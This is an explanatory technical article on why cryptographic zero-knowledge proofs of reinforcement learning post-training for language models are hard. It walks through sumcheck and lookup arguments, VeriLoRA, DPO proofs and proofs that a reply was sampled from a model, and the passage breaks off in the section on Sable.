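# Obstacles to cryptographically proving reinforcement learning post-training of language models

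## What a proof of RL post-training would have to show

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In most of that training, the model learns to predict a very large body of existing text. Developers then adjust the weights in a second stage, called post-training. Some post-training teaches the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scorer grades them, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

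Outsiders see almost none of this. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a fine-tuning service may skip part of a customer's data or use different settings, and that a training pipeline may leave out a declared privacy step. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues consider a company that offers a credit-approval model and is accused of neglecting fairness safeguards. A cryptographic proof of training would let the company show, without publishing the model or the data, that it trained the model as specified. Researchers have built cryptographic proofs for single fine-tuning steps on fixed data and, more recently, for whole replies generated by a model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one for an RL run on a language model.

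### Relations, witnesses and commitments

Every cryptographic proof concerns a relation, which is an exact mathematical condition on some public values and some hidden ones. The hidden values that satisfy the condition are called the witness. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives an example. Alice picks a random password x and publishes z = h(x), where h is a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to run backwards. Later she wants to convince Bob that she is the person who published z. The public value is z, the witness is x, and the relation is h(x) = z. Alice could send Bob x, but then he could impersonate her. She needs to convince him that she knows a suitable x without revealing anything else.

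A proof system needs three properties here. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement passes the check. Soundness means that a prover with a false statement fails it, except with negligible probability. Many practical systems offer a slightly weaker form of soundness, in which convincing proofs of false statements exist but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. Thaler reserves the word "arguments" for these systems. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, someone without the witness must be able to fake a record of the conversation between prover and verifier that no efficient test can tell apart from a real one. If they can, the real conversation cannot have leaked anything useful.

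A proof can be very short and quick to check yet still leak the model's weights, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A developer with a proprietary model therefore also needs the proof to be zero-knowledge.

A verifier who never sees the weights still needs a way to hold the prover to one set of them. The prover can provide this with a commitment, a short fingerprint of a large piece of data. It must be binding (the prover cannot later claim it stands for different data) and hiding (it reveals nothing about the data). The prover can open the commitment at a chosen position by revealing the value there, with evidence that it matches the fingerprint. One common construction builds a tree by hashing the data in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until a single value remains at the top.

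Garg and colleagues use commitments to define what a proof of training establishes. Such a proof shows that the prover has a model matching one commitment and a dataset matching another, and that running a stated training algorithm on that dataset produces that model. They write this as model = C(data, rand), where C is the public algorithm and rand is the randomness it uses. Once the prover has committed to the data and the randomness, only one model is correct, and soundness means that the prover cannot get any other model accepted. They add that the verifier can supply the randomness to stop the prover from picking values that suit it, which matters a good deal for RL.

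None of this bears on whether C was a sensible algorithm. A valid proof of a bad recipe is still valid.

### Sumcheck and lookup arguments

AI chips compute with floating-point numbers, but proof systems work in a finite field, such as the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by p. The prover therefore has to rewrite the computation as an arithmetic circuit, made up of additions and multiplications in the field. Real numbers become fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. At a scale of 100, 1.25 becomes 125 and 0.5 becomes 50. Their product is 6,250 at a scale of 10,000. Converting it back to a scale of 100 gives 62.5, which is not an integer, so the circuit has to include a rounding rule and apply it after almost every multiplication.

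Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and the standard tool for proving it is the sumcheck protocol. Suppose a prover claims that M × N = P, where M has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), N has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and P has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Each matrix then has a simple formula that reproduces its four entries:

- M(u, w) = 1 + 2u + w
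- N(w, v) = 5 + 2w + v
- P(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv

The formulas can also be evaluated at points that don't correspond to matrix entries, such as u = 10, and the protocol checks them at such points. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The verifier picks u and v at random, say 10 and 20. The claimed product gives P(10, 20) = 1,119, which leaves remainder 8.
2. If P is right, then M(10, w) × N(w, 20), summed over w = 0 and w = 1, must also come to 8. The prover sends this expression as a polynomial in w, g(w) = 20 + 67w + 2w². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 20 + 89 = 109, which leaves 8.
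3. The verifier picks a random w, say 3, and finds g(3) = 37. It then asks the prover to open the commitments to M and N at that point. They give M(10, 3) = 24 and N(3, 20) = 31, and 24 × 31 = 744 leaves 37 as well. The verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover cheats by putting 51 in the bottom right corner of P. The value at (10, 20) changes from 8 to 6, so the prover has to send a polynomial whose two values add up to 6. The polynomial 19 + 67w + 2w² meets this condition and passes step 2, but at w = 3 it gives 36, while the committed matrices still give 37. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so even the best forgery has at most a 2 in 101 chance of passing when w is chosen at random. There is a similar small chance that u or v was an unlucky pick, since a zero would hide the false entry.

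Larger matrices need more rounds, and each round fixes one more variable at random. A sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove that, for a polynomial in m variables, each of degree at most d, a false claim survives with probability at most md divided by the field's size. With a 128-bit prime field, that probability is negligible. The verifier needs only one value from each matrix at a random point, which the commitments supply, so it never multiplies the matrices. In practice, a hash of the messages so far usually replaces the verifier's random numbers, so the exchange becomes a single file that anyone can check.

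Sumcheck works well for sums of products but badly for exponentials and square roots, so provers handle a network's non-linear functions with a lookup argument. A public table lists all the valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair used in the computation appears in the table. For example, one common function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For integer inputs from −2 to 2, its table holds (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the network used (−1, 0) once and (2, 2) twice, and the prover has committed to those three pairs.

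The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover merges each pair into one value, the input plus 10 times the output. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22, and the used pairs become −1, 22, 22. The prover also commits to a count of how often it used each table entry: 0, 1, 0, 0, 2. The verifier then picks another random number β, and the prover shows that

1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) + 1/(β + 22) = 1/(β − 1) + 2/(β + 22)

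with the used pairs on the left and the counted table entries on the right. A forged pair such as (−1, 1) would merge to 9 and add the term 1/(β + 9) on the left. The table has nothing to match it, so in a large field the two sides would almost surely differ.

The functions in real language models are smoother than this one and take a much wider range of inputs, so the table cannot list every input. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for proving fine-tuning steps that was later renamed VeriLoRA, splits each input into a coarse value and a remainder. With a step of 100, an input of 1,237 becomes 12 with remainder 37. One lookup shows that the output is the table's entry for 12, and two more show that the split was correct and that the remainder lies in the allowed range. The remainder does not affect the output, so the prover shows only that the output matches a table that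 approximates the model's original function.

Matrix products and lookups together cover nearly all the computation in a neural network, including the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) divides a prover's work into committing to the witness and proving that the committed witness is valid. For a network, the witness includes every intermediate value of the computation, so it is far larger than the weights alone.

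### The reinforcement learning loop

In RL the model under training has the name policy, because it is a rule for choosing the next token. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loop for language models. One turn of it goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a prompt set.
2. Let the policy write one or more complete replies to each prompt. Each reply is a rollout. The software picks every token at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield quite different replies.
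3. Give each rollout a score.
4. Turn the scores into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout did than some baseline.
5. Change the weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.
6. Start again, with the new weights writing the next rollouts.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the policy writes four replies. Two give 102 and score 1, and the other two score 0. One common baseline for a reply is the average score of the other replies to the same prompt. Each correct reply then has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3, and each wrong one has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of −2/3. If all four replies had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this prompt. So a reply's effect on the weights depends on the other replies' scores as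 well as on its own text.

A proof of the run also has to cover any other models the recipe uses. Many recipes keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before RL, and penalise the policy for drifting from it, though Lambert notes that much recent work on reasoning drops this penalty. Some algorithms also train a value model alongside the policy, which estimates token by token how well a reply is going.

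The scores in step 3 come from either a reward model or a programmatic verifier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements about which of two replies is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a programmatic verifier, ordinary code that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs unit tests on a program the model wrote. "Verifiable" here means that code can check the reply. It does not refer to cryptographic verification of the training, which is as opaque to an outsider as in any other RL run.

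Programmatic verifiers and reward models differ in what the prover has to commit to. A programmatic verifier can be a public file, but a reward model comes from an earlier training run on human data. A proof that the RL run used reward model X does not show how X was produced.

### Two relations side by side

The table compares one step of supervised fine-tuning with one step of RL. W stands for the old weights and W′ for the new ones, including any running averages that the training algorithm carries from step to step. Square brackets mark the places where RL makes the proof harder.

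| | Supervised step | RL step |
|---|---|---|
| Public values | Commitments to W, W′ and the dataset; the training program | Commitments to W, W′ and the prompt set; the declared randomness, scorer and training program |
| Witness | W, W′, the batch, all intermediate values | W, W′, prompts x, rollouts y, scores s, advantages a, all intermediate values |
| Origin of the batch | The batch consists of entries in the committed dataset | x consists of entries in the committed prompt set; y = Sample(W, x, randomness) [sampling]; s = Score(x, y) [scoring] [outside feedback] |
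| New weights | W′ = Update(W, batch) | a = Advantage(s) and W′ = Update(W, x, y, a) [update] |
| Arithmetic | Both sides of each equation use the declared number format | The same, across sampling, scoring and updating [numerical agreement] |

In supervised training, the data exists before training begins, so a developer can commit to the entire dataset on the first day. Each later proof then only has to show that the right entries went into the batch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves that a declared rule chose those entries, either in a way that anyone can replay or with the entries' positions hidden. In RL, only the prompts exist on the first day. The model generates the rollouts for step 500 using its weights after step 499, and those weights depend on every earlier batch.

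Committing to each batch of rollouts as it appears and then proving the supervised relation (with advantages as extra data) would not solve this problem. The proof would be sound, but it would show only that W′ follows from W and the committed text. It would not show that the text is an unfiltered sample from W, which is what distinguishes RL from ordinary training on texts the developer chose. The prover could have written the replies by hand, copied them from another company's model, or sampled a thousand and kept the ten that praise its products.

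Garg and colleagues saw a version of this problem. Their definition assumes that the trainer commits honestly to the data, and when another model produced the data, they suggest that this model digitally sign its output. That works well enough if someone else runs the other model. But in RL, the model being trained generates the data, and the prover runs that model, so the prover would be signing its own claims.

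In principle, the equation model = C(data, rand) already covers RL. If "data" means the prompts and C includes the sampling and scoring, then committing to the prompts and the randomness fixes every rollout and every later set of weights, leaving the prover nothing to choose. RL with a programmatic verifier therefore seems to be the same problem with a much larger computation. The equation fails when C depends on something that is not a computation, such as a person's judgment.

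The proof must also link each training step to the next. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the prover commits to the new model after each iteration and attaches a proof covering all iterations so far, without fixing their number in advance. An RL run could use the same chain, but each link would also have to prove that the rollouts were generated with the same committed weights W that the update starts from, because otherwise a prover could sample from one model and train another.

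Each marked place in the table requires a different proof. For sampling, the prover must show that a particular sequence of random draws from the policy's probabilities produced the reply, with each token changing the probabilities of the next. The randomness also needs more care than in supervised training, where it mostly determines the order of the data, because in RL it determines their content. A prover who can choose the seed can try many and keep the one whose rollouts it prefers, so the seed must be fixed before the prover can see what rollouts it produces.

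Scoring with a reward model is another pass through a neural network, so sumcheck and lookups suit it. They are less suited to unit tests, which run ordinary code that branches, loops and reads from memory, and very little of that code resembles matrix multiplication.

When feedback comes from outside the computation, such as a human rater's preference for one reply or the results of a live web search during a rollout, there is no function that the prover could show it evaluated correctly. The best available substitute is evidence of where the feedback came from. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle, a system that delivers outside data to a program with a guarantee of its source, can establish that a weather report came from a certain website but not that it is raining. Similarly, a signature could tie a rating to a rater's account but would not show whether the rater read the replies.

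The update is the part of RL post-training most like supervised fine-tuning, since both run the network forwards and backwards. RL adds advantages, often a comparison with the reference model, and often a correction for rollouts from slightly older weights. The relation being proved must define all of these exactly.

Numerical agreement matters for every entry in the column. Developers usually sample rollouts with one piece of software and update the weights with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. The proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured add a third arithmetic, because they first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers. Small differences can have large effects when a random draw lands near a boundary. Suppose the draw is 0.50005 and the software picks the first of two tokens whenever the draw is below that token's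 probability. If one program computes the probability as 0.5001 and another as 0.5000, they pick different tokens, and the replies may have little in common after that. The equation y = Sample(W, x, randomness) is then false in the prover's arithmetic, even though nobody cheated.

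## VeriLoRA and DPO: proving fine-tuning on fixed data

Researchers have already built provers for the supervised relation, starting with very small models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues published a scheme for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proof of the whole training run takes an hour of commitments and ten minutes of proving for a model with about 1,000 weights.

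Kaizen, a 2024 scheme by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, extended this to deep networks. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, Liang and colleagues give a proving time of 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) per training iteration. At that rate, a thousand iterations would take about ten days.

The verifier has much less work to do, because Kaizen combines the proofs for successive iterations into one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it ran the check and that the check passed. The proof for iteration 500 then shows that update 500 was correct and that the prover had a valid proof for iterations 1 to 499. The verifier needs only the newest proof, which for VGG-11 is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check.

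### What VeriLoRA proves

Language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights as VGG-11. To keep the problem manageable, the two systems that prove fine-tuning steps for them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, called an adapter, for some of them. The model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8 (the width of B and the height of A), B and A together have 65,536.

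Liao, Wang and colleagues presented VeriLoRA at a security conference in February 2026. It adapts one matrix in each layer, the value projection, which helps determine what information passes between tokens. The prover commits to the frozen weights and the starting adapters, then proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update.

In the forward pass, sumcheck covers the matrix products and lookups cover the rest. The hardest function to look up is softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. To avoid the division, the prover subtracts a constant from every score, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1. The resulting exponents cover too wide a range for one table, so the prover splits each one into digits. For example, e^−1.37 equals e^−1 × e^−0.3 × e^−0.07, so three tables with ten entries each can replace one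 table with a thousand. Liao and colleagues use five digits, with 65,536 entries per table.

The prover picks the constant, so the verifier also has to know that the results add up to 1. Otherwise, a cheating prover could inflate or shrink a whole row of probabilities. Liao and colleagues don't include this condition in their list of softmax checks. Adding it would take little extra computation, and Akgül and colleagues include it in their design.

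The backward pass uses the same tools, with extra lookups for the derivative of the activation function, for transposed matrices and for entry-by-entry products. It ends with a matrix G, which shows how the loss would change with each entry of W + BA. The gradients for the adapters are then G × Aᵀ for B and Bᵀ × G for A, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Suppose B is the column (1, 0), A is the row (2, 1), and G has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The gradient for B is (2, 5) and the gradient for A is (1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the new B is (0.8, −0.5) and the new A is (1.9, 1). The update involves only multiplication and subtraction on small matrices, so proving it takes roughly 0.2 seconds at most. Almost all the proving time is spent on the forward and backward passes, which take about equally long.

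The prover joins these pieces by working backwards from the final result. It reduces each claim about an operation's output to a claim about that operation's inputs until only claims about committed values are left, and then opens the commitments.

### What a step costs

Liao and colleagues needed 122 seconds to prove a step for a 3-billion-parameter model and up to 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The prover allocated a total of 2.6 to 3.9 TB of GPU memory across all layers, but it handled them one at a time and never needed more than 80 GB at once.

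LoRA greatly reduces the work of committing to the model's weights. The base weights never change, so the prover can commit to them once and reuse that commitment at every step, as Xia and colleagues point out. In an RL run that updates every weight, the prover would have to commit to the full model again after each update.

Liao and colleagues estimate that training with a proof is about three orders of magnitude slower than training without one, but their timings suggest a smaller gap. On the 3-billion-parameter model, a training step took 0.89 seconds without a proof. Proving that step took 137 times as long, or about 310 times with the commitments included.

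Xia and colleagues reran the VeriLoRA code and report that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step takes 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it without a proof. Their highest figure comes from a 253-second proof on a text of 2,048 tokens, which implies that the unproved step took 23 milliseconds. That is too fast for a whole model, because the forward pass alone needs about 29 trillion arithmetic operations. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion per second at 16-bit precision, so the pass would take more than 90 milliseconds. The unproved step must have covered only part of the model, perhaps a single layer. If the proof covered the same part, proving a full step would take far longer than 253 seconds. If the proof covered the whole model, the overhead is probably closer to 1,000 times. Either way, proving a step on a text of this length takes minutes or longer.

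Proving time grows with the length of the text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues measured 38 seconds at 64 tokens, 76 seconds at 512 and 253 seconds at 2,048. Opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, while opening the commitments to the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds. For long replies, then, the length of the text accounts for most of the time, rather than the size of the frozen model.

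Checking the proofs was also slower, taking 12 to 47 seconds compared with less than 4 in the original tests. That is tolerable for one step, but VeriLoRA does not fold its steps together, so a verifier would need at least ten hours to check a run of 3,000 steps.

### What VeriLoRA leaves out

VeriLoRA's protocol loops over many training steps, but VeriLoRA reports timings only for one mini-batch containing a single example. No one has published a proof of a whole VeriLoRA run.

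The protocol requires the trainer to sample each mini-batch from the training set, but it also doesn't prove that the trainer did so. The trainer could leave out half of a customer's data, or train on different data entirely, and each step would still verify.

Finally, the update is plain gradient descent, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate. Developers more often fine-tune language models with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second and shrinks each weight slightly. A proof of AdamW updates has to carry both averages from step to step and include lookups for the square roots.

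### The manifest and sampler in Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Akgül and colleagues designed Verifiable Fine-Tuning to fill all these gaps. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the starting model, the dataset and a manifest. The manifest lists the data sources and their licences, the preprocessing code, the rule for choosing batches, the position and rank of the adapters, the AdamW settings and the numerical error that the proof allows. The proof for each step includes a check that its constants match the manifest. When Akgül and colleagues tampered with the learning rate mid-run, the proof failed.

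The dataset commitment is a hash tree with one leaf per example. For batches that anyone can replay, a pseudorandom generator turns a shared seed and the step number into a list of dataset positions. To hide the positions, the prover shows only that the examples are somewhere in the tree, which adds about 6% to the proving time. The trainer then also supplies the seed in secret, so it can try several seeds unless one is fixed in advance. The prover can also show that a batch schedule respects a quota, such as at most 5% medical examples per epoch (one pass through the data).

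Proving each step takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for texts of 2,048 tokens on a server with up to four 80 GB GPUs. The system then folds the step proofs in pairs until one is left. Folding 10,000 of them takes 8.7 minutes, and a laptop can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. The fixed-point arithmetic raises the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

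These figures would make proving a whole fine-tuning run practical already, but they are hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Akgül and colleagues never name the base model. At their batch size of 64, proving takes about a quarter of a second per example, while Xia and colleagues needed 253 seconds for one example of the same length with VeriLoRA. Four GPUs and a better proof system might explain part of this thousandfold gap, but hardly all of it. The formula for proof size includes terms for the adapters and attention but none for the frozen weights, which account for most of the arithmetic in a language model. And an epoch of 10,000 steps doesn't fit their main dataset, whose 200,000 examples would fill only 3,125 batches of 64.

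The error tolerance also appears far too loose for weight updates. The proof accepts a new weight if it lies within a stated tolerance of the correct value, and the default tolerance includes 0.003 for the softmax approximation alone. That is reasonable for a single softmax, but AdamW typically moves a weight by only about the learning rate per step, and 0.0001 is a common learning rate for LoRA. If the tolerance applies to the weights themselves, as the description suggests, a dishonest trainer could move each adapter weight by up to thirty times the size of an honest update, in any direction, at every step and still pass.

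The manifest and the sampler are still useful as a design because they show what a developer would have to publish before training. The VeriLoRA measurements are stronger evidence of what provers can do today, but they cover only one step on one example.

### The DPO loss

The fixed dataset in such a system need not consist of model answers. It could also hold preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model on triples, each made up of a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. The loss for one triple is

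loss = −log σ(m), where

m = β × [(log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)) − (log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x))]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to the whole reply y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the reference model gives it. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 0.1. The preferred reply has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model, so training has raised it by 2. The rejected reply has log-probabilities of −50 and −45 respectively, so training has lowered it by 5. The margin m is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 and the loss is 0.40. The update pushes the preferred reply's log-probability up and the rejected reply's down, each with a weight of β × σ(−m), which is 0.033 here. When training starts, the policy and the reference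 model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.05. The weight shrinks as the margin grows.

Ordinary RLHF would first train a reward model r on the preferences and then look for the policy with the highest average reward, minus β times a measure of its drift from the reference model. DPO skips the reward model because this second problem has a known solution. The best policy is

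π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible reply. But under the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, a rater prefers y⁺ with probability σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). Both replies answer the same prompt, so the two Z terms cancel, and the reward difference is exactly m. Minimising the DPO loss therefore fits a reward model to the preferences, with the policy itself as the reward model.

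DPO's loss refers only to replies already in the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training. DPO needs only two models, the policy and a reference model. PPO, an RL algorithm that developers often use for RLHF, also uses a reward model and a value model, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

### What a proof of a DPO step would add

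As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of a DPO step. The closest thing is a short sketch by Akgül and colleagues, who suggest swapping the supervised loss for a preference loss and checking the log-probability ratios in fixed-point arithmetic. They didn't measure it. The change does look modest. The prover would have to show that:

1. The triple is an entry in the committed dataset, chosen by the declared rule, with the preferred reply in the preferred position. (Swapping the two would reverse the training.)
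2. The policy's log-probabilities for both replies are correct.
3. The reference model's log-probabilities for both replies are correct.
4. The margin m and the resulting weight follow from these four numbers.
5. The backward pass through both replies, with that weight, leads to the new adapters.

The prover can compute the policy's log-probabilities with a teacher-forced pass. Because the reply already exists, one forward pass over the prompt and reply gives the probability of every token, and the prover adds up their logarithms. A supervised step includes almost the same pass, but its update needs only the probabilities, while DPO also needs their logarithms because the margin depends on them.

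Computing the margin takes only simple arithmetic. The only new non-linear function is the log-sigmoid in the loss, which needs one lookup per pair. If the developer doesn't need to prove the value of the loss, the lookup can return σ(−m) directly, since the update uses nothing else.

The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities never change. The prover can compute them once for the whole dataset, prove them and commit to the results, and then only has to open two numbers at each training step. If the LoRA adapters start at zero, the reference model is the base model without its adapters, so the existing commitment to the base weights covers it.

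If a developer commits to these reference values without proving them, a dishonest trainer can use false values to filter the data. For the pair in the example, the trainer could claim that the reference log-probability of the preferred reply was −142 instead of −42. The margin would rise from 0.7 to 10.7, and the pair's weight would fall from 0.033 to about 0.000002. The pair would still be in the dataset and the proof would still count it, but it would have practically no effect on the model.

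This would make a DPO step two to three times as much work to prove as a supervised one. If a forward or backward pass over one reply counts as one unit, in line with VeriLoRA's roughly equal timings, a supervised example takes two units and a DPO pair takes four, plus two for the reference model the first time the pair is used. Storing the reference values therefore doesn't reduce the work in a run that goes through the data only once, but it lets the prover finish that part before training begins, on as many machines as are available. The loss function should add little, since the output head took between 0.1% and 1.5% of the proving time in the forward-only proofs of Liang and colleagues.

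Rounding matters less here than in RL because it can't change any of the tokens. If the prover's arithmetic shifts every token's log-probability by 0.001 in the same direction, the total error over a 500-token reply is 0.5. With β at 0.1, this moves the margin in the example from 0.7 to 0.75 or 0.65 and changes the pair's weight by about 3%.

### Does DPO avoid the problems of RL?

DPO counts as fine-tuning on fixed data if the developer commits to the preference pairs before training and claims only to have trained on them. The developer then has no sampling, scoring or advantage calculation to prove. The preferences still come from outside the computation, but the developer collects them before the commitment and cannot change them afterwards.

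Liang and colleagues go further and treat DPO and PPO alike, since each only replaces the training loss with another function of one or two forward passes. That is true of the update, but it leaves out where the replies came from. Their origin doesn't affect the weights in DPO with fixed pairs, but proving it is most of the difficulty in PPO.

A developer could therefore choose DPO just to make training provable, but the resulting model might be weaker. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO-based methods, but they only tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns that DPO may explore fewer kinds of reply than RL and is sensitive to wrong labels. A fixed dataset also can't contain the mistakes that the model will make halfway through training, so the model gets no direct feedback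 on them.

Online DPO deals with this by generating the pairs during training. The current policy generates two or more replies to a prompt, a reward model or a person picks the better one, and the update uses the resulting pair. Iterative DPO does this in rounds. The policy generates a large batch of pairs, is trained on them, and generates the next batch with its new weights. The loss formula is unchanged, but the dataset now depends on the policy.

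In online DPO, as in RL, a trainer that commits to each batch of pairs as it appears could still cheat by sampling fifty replies to a prompt and committing only to the two that suit it. Online DPO therefore needs the same sampling and scoring proofs as RL, for at least two replies per pair.

Iterative DPO still has some advantages over RL that updates the weights after every batch of rollouts. All the replies in a round come from the same weights, so the prover can work on them in parallel against a single commitment, and there is no value model to prove. But if each round also takes the latest policy as its new reference model, the prover can't reuse the stored reference values and has to compute and prove new ones for the new pairs.

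A developer with fixed pairs may also need sampling proofs if it claims more than the DPO relation covers. For example, if it claims that the starting model wrote every reply in the dataset, it needs a sampling proof for each one. This is the easiest version of the problem, because all the replies come from one set of weights and the prover can finish before the first update.

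## Sable and FlashProve: proving that a reply was sampled from the model

A developer who claims that a model wrote its own training text must prove, for every reply, that the committed weights and the declared random numbers produce exactly those tokens. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the computation for zero-knowledge checks of a language model's output at thousands of times that of plain inference, which ruled them out for large models. By November, two systems had reduced this to less than 100 times, one for a model with 32 billion weights and the other for a model with 400 billion. Both are meant for customers who want to know which model answered them. RL requires the same kind of proof, plus guarantees about randomness and missing replies that those customers mostly don't need.

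### One pass over the finished reply

A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reply another 1,000. The first token of the reply needs a forward pass over 1,000 positions, the second over 1,001, and the last over 1,999. A prover that handled every pass separately would have to cover about 1.5 million positions.

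Ordinary inference software avoids most of this work by keeping intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory and reading them back at each step. A proof of that procedure must also show that each read returns what the software stored. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives two options for a prover that follows the generation step by step, either a circuit that grows with the square of the sequence length or computationally demanding proofs of memory access.

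Sable and FlashProve take a third approach. Once the reply is finished, a teacher-forced pass like the one in a DPO proof recovers the model's probabilities at every position at once. In the example, it covers 1,999 positions, because the last token is never an input to the model. The prover then shows that, at each position, those probabilities and that position's random number select the token in the reply. This takes about 750 times less work than proving every pass.

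Only one reply can pass these checks. Each token must be the one that the weights and the random number for its position select, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Even if the developer typed the reply by hand, a reply that passes is the same text the model would have written.

Earlier provers handled parts of this task. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that zkLLM, from 2024, proved a pass over 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds, but Gailly and colleagues count it only as a proof of components such as softmax. Their system, DeepProve, covers every generated token, at 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights, and 86 for Gemma 3. At the Gemma 3 rate, a 1,000-token reply takes about 12 minutes to prove, though DeepProve can reach 1,855 tokens per minute with the work spread over several machines.

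### Proving a random draw

To draw a token at random, the software can lay the tokens end to end along a line, give each a length proportional to its probability, and pick the one on which a random point falls. This is inverse-CDF sampling. Sable uses a version with integers. Each token gets a weight of 4,096 × e^(its score − the highest score), rounded to the nearest integer. For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, at a temperature of 1, this gives:

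| Token | Score | Weight | Stretch of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 4,096 | 0 to 4,095 |
| no | 1 | 1,507 | 4,096 to 5,602 |
| maybe | 0 | 554 | 5,603 to 6,156 |

The weights add up to 6,157. If the random number is 0.75, the point is 0.75 × 6,157 = 4,617.75, or 4,617 after rounding down, and the token is "no". The prover has to show four things:

1. Each weight is the correct table entry for its score (one lookup per token in the vocabulary).
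2. The weights before "no" add up to 4,096, the weight of "no" is 1,507 and the total is 6,157. One sumcheck over the vocabulary covers all three sums.
3. The point 4,617 follows from the random number and the total.
4. The point lies on the stretch for "no". The prover shows that 4,617 − 4,096 = 521 and 5,602 − 4,617 = 985 both lie in a range of permitted values that starts at zero.

A prover who wanted "maybe" instead would need 4,617 − 5,603 = −986 to lie in that range. Sable's field has 2,130,706,433 elements and no negative numbers, so −986 becomes 2,130,705,447. The check fails because this is above the range's upper limit of about 1.07 billion.

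Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is simpler to prove. The prover shows that the chosen token's score is at least as high as every other score, with a fixed rule for ties.

The rounding gives a weight of zero to any token less than 1/8,192 as likely as the top token, so the model can never produce it. RL depends on occasional unlikely tokens to discover better answers. A developer using this sampler would also have to declare the truncated distribution as its policy.

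### Sable

Floating-point results can change in the last digits with the batch size or the order of additions, so step-by-step generation and a single pass over the same text may disagree about which token to choose when two are nearly tied. Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, avoids this by converting the model to an integer version and proving that version exactly. A conversion program rounds the weights to integers from −127 to 127. The inputs to the matrix products are also small integers, with scales that are powers of two, so rescaling takes only a bit shift and a fixed rounding rule. Public tables supply the exponentials and other non-linear functions. Integer sums are the same in any order, so a given prompt and seed can produce only one reply.

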